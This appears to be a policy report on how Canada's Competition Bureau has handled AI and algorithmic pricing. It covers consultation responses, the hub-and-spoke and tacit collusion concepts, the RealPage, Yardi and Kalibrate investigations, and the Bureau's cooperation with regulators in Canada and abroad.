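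Option consommateurs was also concerned about prices that AI tailors to each customer. If a company can estimate the most that someone will pay, it can charge close to that amount, and shoppers who all see different prices cannot easily compare them. Parliament added excessive and unfair selling prices to the list of anti-competitive acts in December 2023, but Option consommateurs noted that nobody yet knew how that would apply. The Canadian Marketing Association described personalisation more favourably in its *Submission to the Competition Bureau* (2024), as a way to give people relevant discounts. Both can happen at once, because a system that finds the customers who need a discount also finds those who would pay more. The Canadian Marketing Association accepted that pricing algorithms could encourage opportunistic behaviour in markets with little competition.

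### Deceptive marketing and when to label AI content

More than a third of the submissions, or at least ten, raised concerns about deceptive marketing. Respondents mentioned fake reviews and endorsements, deepfakes, and phishing messages that AI adapts to each victim. They broadly agreed that labels on AI-generated content could help, but some wanted them on all such content and others only where the risk of deception was higher.

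Option consommateurs wanted companies to disclose whenever they use AI to create or retouch an advertisement. The Canadian Marketing Association would require disclosure only when the use of AI is not obvious, so that consumers do not see too many disclaimers. If a restaurant used AI to brighten the background of a burger photograph, Option consommateurs' rule would require a label, while the association's would require one only if customers would not expect this kind of editing.

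The first rule is easier to apply, but if most advertisements involve some AI, people may see the label so often that they stop noticing it. The second requires fewer labels but leaves companies to judge what is obvious. Neither rule does much to stop fraudsters, who have no reason to label their work. If AI makes the burger look twice its real size, the advertisement misleads customers with or without a label, and the marketers pointed out that the *Competition Act* already prohibits that.

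Chatbots can mislead customers too. Option consommateurs cited *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a British Columbia tribunal found that the airline's chatbot had misled a passenger about bereavement fares and ruled in his favour. The association wanted guidelines for companies that use chatbots, including training for programmers on what the company must legally tell its customers.

### Where respondents agreed

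The Competition Bureau found strong agreement among respondents that rules should be technology-neutral, meaning based on principles such as transparency, consent and non-discrimination rather than aimed at a particular technology. Respondents feared that detailed rules for AI would soon be outdated and burden small firms most.

They drew different conclusions from this principle. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce used a similar argument to oppose new regulation for the sector. Option consommateurs wanted neutral wording so that the law could cover collusion by algorithms as well as by people. Manne and colleagues, who otherwise favoured restraint, suggested that Canada adopt rules specifically for AI that sort systems by risk, as the European Union's AI Act does.

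Respondents also wanted a clear definition of AI. The obvious candidate was the one in the proposed *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, which the Competition Bureau had quoted in its discussion paper. But that bill died in January 2025, the month the What We Heard report came out, leaving the definition unsettled.

Many respondents encouraged further research, and several urged the Bureau to use its new power to conduct market studies. They suggested it examine partnerships and acquisitions, competition within and between the layers of the supply chain, and the use of AI for anti-competitive conduct. A study could settle some factual disagreements, such as how many contracts between cloud companies and start-ups are exclusive, which respondents mostly had to infer from public reports.

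### The C.D. Howe Institute's framework

In *Chipping In*, an April 2026 guide for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Toronto think tank, Daniel Schwanen recommends that the Bureau judge each AI competition case on its own facts and avoid rigid market definitions. This approach suits a field where one company may design chips, supply cloud services and develop models, but it also makes it harder for companies to predict what the Bureau will challenge.

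Schwanen's more unusual proposal is that the Bureau should hold back when it assesses the effect of a dominant company if public policy already gives smaller firms access to compute, data or open-source models. The reasoning is that a start-up with access to a public computing facility can refuse bad terms from a cloud company, so the cloud company's market share gives it less power. He also thinks the Bureau should press for change where policy creates barriers.

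The effect of public computing power depends on how much the government provides. Canada's 2024 budget committed C$2.4 billion to AI, mainly for computing power. Even if those were US dollars, that would be less than 0.3% of Anthropic's spending commitments in late 2026. The funding could give Canadian start-ups an alternative for training small models or adapting existing ones, but a company trying to train a leading model would still need a large commercial supplier.

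## What the Bureau did next, alone and with other authorities

The Competition Bureau pursued algorithmic pricing further than any other concern that respondents raised about AI. In 2025 it consulted the public on the subject, closed an investigation into two suppliers of rent-setting software, and made pricing the main topic when Canada hosted the G7 competition authorities. It did much less about chips, cloud computing and foundation models.

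### What counts as algorithmic pricing

The Competition Bureau's *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025), a second discussion paper, describes three components of algorithmic pricing. The first is automation, meaning that software does the work without a person. The second is price optimization, in which the software looks for the most profitable price and either sets or recommends it. The third is the data that both need, such as competitors' prices, stock levels or a customer's past purchases.

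Some pricing algorithms follow fixed rules. A shop selling a singer's merchandise might raise the price of a T-shirt whenever daily sales pass 100, and the rule stays the same until someone changes it. Others use AI to learn from how the market responds to each price, and can improve without human help.

The Bureau also distinguishes dynamic pricing, which responds to market conditions, from personalized pricing, which responds to the customer. In its examples, a ride costs $30 on a rainy concert night and $15 at a quiet time, while a hotel offers a $300 room to a frequent business traveller and a $200 room to a bargain hunter. Many firms feed data about both the market and the customer into the same system, so the distinction can be hard to apply.

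The Bureau counted more than 60 companies in Canada that offer algorithmic services and claim to help businesses optimize prices. This count gives little idea of how many prices their software affects. The Bureau asked respondents how common pricing algorithms were in Canada.

### How a shared supplier could align rivals' prices

Suppose five landlords in the same city buy the same rent-setting software. Each uploads its rents and vacancies, including figures its rivals would not normally see. The supplier pools the data and recommends a rent for every flat.

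A landlord acting alone might cut the rent to fill an empty building, taking tenants from the other four landlords. Software that aims for the highest combined profit would recommend against the cut, because it also counts the other landlords' losses. If all five usually accept the recommendations, their rents can rise together even if they never speak to each other. The software's supplier can strengthen this effect by encouraging landlords to follow the recommendations.

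The Competition Bureau calls this arrangement hub-and-spoke, with the supplier as the hub and the landlords as the spokes. If the landlords also coordinate directly with each other, they form a "rim", which indicates an explicit agreement. Without a rim, the coordination may be tacit.

In its submission on the paper, the International Center for Law & Economics recommended a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the US Federal Trade Commission. She asked whether a "guy named Bob" could legally collect every firm's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge. If Bob can't, an algorithm probably can't either. The test works well when firms share a supplier, but it is less helpful when each firm runs its own algorithm, because nobody is in Bob's position.

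### How algorithms could collude without an agreement

Rivals can keep prices high without a shared supplier if each expects the others to match any price cut. Software makes that response faster. In an invented example, two petrol stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, earning $500 each. If one cuts its margin to 9 cents and takes all the customers, it earns $900 a day. Once the other responds and they split sales equally again at a margin of 4 cents, each earns $200.

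If the rival takes a week to respond, the station that cut its price gains $2,800, and it would take more than nine days of low prices to cancel that gain. If the rival's software responds within an hour, the station gains less than $17, which about 80 minutes of low prices would cancel, so it has little reason to cut its price.

A learning algorithm could discover this by trial and error. When it tries a lower price, the other station's system matches it and profits fall, but when it tries a higher price, the other system follows and profits rise. After enough rounds, both systems might settle on high prices. The Competition Bureau points to research showing that AI could learn coordinated strategies without human instruction.

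The risk of coordination is higher in markets with few firms, similar products, and prices that rivals can see and that change often. High barriers to entry also raise the risk, because they keep out newcomers who could undercut the existing firms. The petrol market has many of these features. Coordination is harder for a shop with thousands of products and costs unlike its rivals', because the most profitable joint price is difficult to work out.

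Cartel law is harder to apply to separate learning algorithms than to a shared supplier because prosecutors have to prove an agreement. With a shared supplier, they can look for one in contracts, messages and the data that firms handed over. Two algorithms that learned to follow each other may leave no such evidence, and a firm may legally watch a rival's public prices and match them.

The rules on abuse of dominance do not require an agreement, and they can apply to several firms that are dominant together. But the Bureau would still have to show that the firms control the market and have engaged in an anti-competitive practice. Parliament could ban high parallel prices, but firms would then struggle to know which prices were legal.

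The Bureau also thinks an algorithm could let a firm recover the losses from predatory pricing while it is still making them. For example, a firm could lose $5 on each of 100 customers who are about to leave and recover the full $500 by charging 500 loyal customers $1 more each. It could then keep up the predatory pricing for much longer than a firm that has to cover the losses from its savings.

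### What the 2025 consultation found

The Bureau took comments on algorithmic pricing from 10 June to 4 August 2025 and received more than 100 submissions, over three times as many as it had received on AI. Its summary of the findings, published on 22 January 2026, lists four themes (Competition Bureau, 2026). Respondents said that algorithmic pricing can make markets more efficient but can also lead to anti-competitive behaviour. They thought a lack of transparency about data could harm consumers, workers and competition, and they wanted regulation that dealt with anti-competitive conduct without stifling innovation.

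According to Lexpert's *Algorithmic pricing could spur anticompetitive behaviour*, respondents called algorithmic pricing unfair, discriminatory and exploitative of vulnerable consumers. A company can charge people different prices based on their personal characteristics without colluding with anyone, so stronger cartel law would not address that complaint. If the company misleads customers about what data it collects or why, the Bureau can use deceptive marketing law.

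The Bureau had said the discussion paper was not meant to produce policy recommendations at that stage. It also proposed no change to the law in its January news release. Pratt promised to keep working with Canadians, businesses and foreign partners to understand the issue.

### The investigations into rent and petrol pricing

In January 2025, the Bureau began investigating RealPage and Yardi, two US companies whose software recommends rents. Tenants and advocacy groups had complained, and the US Department of Justice had already sued RealPage, according to Mondaq. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the law firm that Boswell later joined, the Bureau examined three practices for possible abuse of dominance: pooling landlords' confidential data, using algorithms to inflate recommended rents, and including features that made the recommendations easy to accept or hard to decline. The Bureau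 also looked for anti-competitive agreements.

The Bureau closed the case on 10 November 2025, finding that too few landlords used the software for it to harm competition substantially (Competition Bureau, 2025). Use had grown gradually after the products arrived in Canada, but landlords cut back sharply from late 2024, after public concern and scrutiny. That decline began before the Bureau opened its investigation, so the investigation can't be the only cause.

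The case depended on how many landlords used the software, so it left open the harder question of whether the Tribunal would find the same practices illegal if most landlords in a city adopted them. The Bureau issued guidance for landlords, property managers and software suppliers, and said it would keep monitoring the market. DLA Piper's *Competition Bureau closes investigation into RealPage and Yardi* (2025) told businesses to expect continued scrutiny of property technology and of other tools that can align rivals' strategies.

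Another pricing case began before the consultation. In July 2024, the Competition Bureau (2024) obtained a court order requiring Kalibrate to hand over records and written information. Kalibrate gives petrol stations pricing guidance and information about their competitors, and the Bureau is investigating whether this harms competition between stations. In May 2026, the Bureau still listed the case as ongoing and had not concluded that there was any wrongdoing.

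### AI in the two annual plans

The Bureau published its plan for 2025–26 under Boswell (Competition Bureau, 2025) and the next one under Pratt (Competition Bureau, 2026). Both plans list AI among important sectors, but only Boswell's plan promised a specific project closely related to AI.

| | 2025–26 plan (Boswell) | 2026–27 plan (Pratt) |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a priority sector | Yes | Yes |
| Algorithmic pricing | Consultation and research | No project named |
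| Market studies | Launch a new one | Finish the study of small-business lending |
| Other research or advocacy | Data portability | Emerging issues, especially affordability |
| AI in the Bureau's own work | Expand secure use | Expand responsible use |

Pratt took over when the pricing consultation was almost finished, which may explain why her plan does not mention it. The plan also puts more emphasis on affordability, and directs both enforcement and promotion to where they can do most to lower costs for Canadians. Research on AI could still fit under "emerging issues", but it would have to compete with subjects such as food and housing, where the effect on household budgets is easier to see.

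### What the Bureau chose to study instead

The Bureau has used its new market study power on other industries, starting with domestic air travel in July 2024. That October it obtained court orders requiring Air Canada and WestJet to supply information, and it published its recommendations in June 2025. In January 2026 it launched a study of lending to small and medium-sized businesses. BNN Bloomberg's *Competition Bureau to examine food supply chain competition* (2026) reported in June that the Bureau next planned to study how competition along the supply chain from farm to shop affects grocery prices.

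Similar court orders would let the Bureau see contracts between cloud companies and AI developers if it carried out the AI study that several respondents requested in 2024.

France's competition authority opened an inquiry in January 2026 into AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as shopping on a user's behalf. Its report, published on 17 July, covers the practices of developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Digital Policy Alert. The inquiry took about six months, a third of the time Canadian law initially allows for a market study.

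Money may partly explain the Bureau's choices. The Bureau's annual report for 2024–25, *A New Era for Competition in Canada* (2025), puts spending by the Digital Enforcement and Intelligence Branch at about $5.2 million, or 7% of the Bureau's total. The branch worked on the AI consultation, but it also supports investigations across the Bureau.

By May 2026, the Competition Bureau had announced no cases or merger reviews targeting foundation models, compute or AI training data, judging by its news releases since August 2024 and its list of investigations. The investigations it announced later that year were also on other subjects. In September, for example, it began examining rules that can stop grocers from advertising their lowest prices, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Competition Bureau investigates minimum advertised pricing policies in grocery sector* (2026). The Bureau may have done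 AI work that it has not made public, since it handles more than 200 merger reviews a year and announces only a few.

The Bureau's lawsuit against Google over online advertising comes closest to the concerns in the 2024 discussion paper. The Bureau alleges that Google tied its advertising tools together, gave its own tools better access to advertising space, and sometimes accepted negative margins to disadvantage rivals. It wants the Tribunal to make Google sell parts of its advertising business. In March 2026 the Tribunal dismissed Google's constitutional challenge, but it has not yet decided the main case. A win would help the Bureau argue that similar conduct by a cloud company is illegal, although it would still have to prove the facts about that market.

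Two other pieces of work could help AI start-ups indirectly. A Bureau study in January 2026 found that data portability, which makes it easier to switch providers, could save Canadians billions of dollars. In October, Global News' *Competition Bureau chief urges limits on non-compete clauses for workers* (2026) reported that Pratt had called the widespread use of these clauses "concerning". They can prevent employees from joining a competitor, which matters in AI because experienced staff are scarce.

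### Working with other Canadian regulators

The Bureau belongs to the Canadian Digital Regulators Forum, along with the Privacy Commissioner, the telecommunications and broadcasting regulator, and the Copyright Board, which joined in September 2024. The members take one-year turns as chair. They published a paper on synthetic media (images, sound or video that software generates or alters) in September 2025 and hosted a workshop in May 2026.

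The Forum helps when one product raises problems under several laws. If a company clones a singer's voice for a misleading advertisement, the Bureau can examine the claim and the Privacy Commissioner can examine the use of personal information. They can discuss the case through the Forum, but each still has to act under its own law.

It can also help them avoid giving companies conflicting advice. To increase competition, the Bureau might want a large firm to share customer data with a start-up, but the Privacy Commissioner might object if customers have not agreed to it. Data portability is a possible compromise, since it leaves the decision to the customer.

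### The G7 and the OECD

The G7 competition authorities, the European Commission and the OECD met in Rome on 3 and 4 October 2024 to discuss AI. They adopted a communiqué expressing a shared commitment to protect competition in the AI sector, according to France's Autorité de la concurrence (2024). Such a communiqué commits governments politically, but it gives the Bureau no new powers and does not require it to open a case.

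Canada hosted the next summit in Ottawa on 1 and 2 October 2025. According to the Competition Bureau's *Canada hosts G7 Summit discussing competition issues related to algorithmic pricing* (2025), delegates discussed recent cases, ways to detect harmful algorithms and whether policy needed to change. At Canada's request, the OECD wrote a note on algorithmic pricing for the meeting. The authorities also updated their compendium, which describes what each of them does about digital markets.

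The Bureau listed no US delegation in Ottawa and gave no reason. A US absence would matter because RealPage, Yardi and most leading AI companies are headquartered in the United States. The University of Toronto's *G7 Competition Authorities and Policymakers' Meetings* lists a joint communiqué for Rome, and for Tokyo the year before, but only the compendium and the OECD note for Ottawa. According to the Autorité de la concurrence (2025), France took over the G7 presidency for 2026 and planned to host a competition meeting.

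On 23 July 2024, the US Department of Justice, the US Federal Trade Commission, the UK Competition and Markets Authority and the European Commission issued the most specific joint statement on competition in AI. They warned about control of chips, data and expertise, about large firms extending their power into AI, and about partnerships that could weaken competition. Canada did not sign the statement, but this does not suggest that the Bureau disagreed, because its discussion paper had raised many of the same issues four months earlier.

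The Bureau shares its work with other authorities at the OECD and learns from theirs. It helped launch a working group on behavioural science, and in late 2025 it submitted a note on both of its consultations. These exchanges can help an authority recognise a problem that has already appeared elsewhere, but they do not involve handing over a company's confidential contracts.

### Sharing evidence in actual cases

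The Bureau relies on agreements with particular authorities for work on individual cases. Canada has had competition cooperation agreements with the United States since 1995 and with the European Union since 1999. In February 2025, the Bureau signed a memorandum of understanding with the UK authority to strengthen information sharing and help the two cooperate on practices that affect both countries.

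A memorandum cannot override the confidentiality rules in the *Competition Act*. Section 29 prohibits Bureau staff from disclosing information they obtained through court orders, searches or merger notifications, with a few exceptions. They may share it with a Canadian law enforcement agency, or with others to administer or enforce the Act. The Bureau relies on the second exception to share evidence with foreign authorities when this helps its own case. It can also share information if the company that supplied it agrees, as merging firms often do to speed up reviews in several countries.

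If the Bureau obtained a cloud company's contract with an AI developer under a court order, it could discuss the contract with the UK authority if that would help the Bureau investigate the deal. But it could not pass the contract on just because the UK authority wanted it for a separate case.

A foreign authority that needs evidence for a case can ask for formal legal assistance. The *Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters Act* covers criminal cases such as price-fixing, and Part III of the *Competition Act* covers civil ones such as abuse of dominance. Both routes depend on agreements between governments and go through the Minister of Justice and a Canadian court, so they are much slower than a call between investigators.
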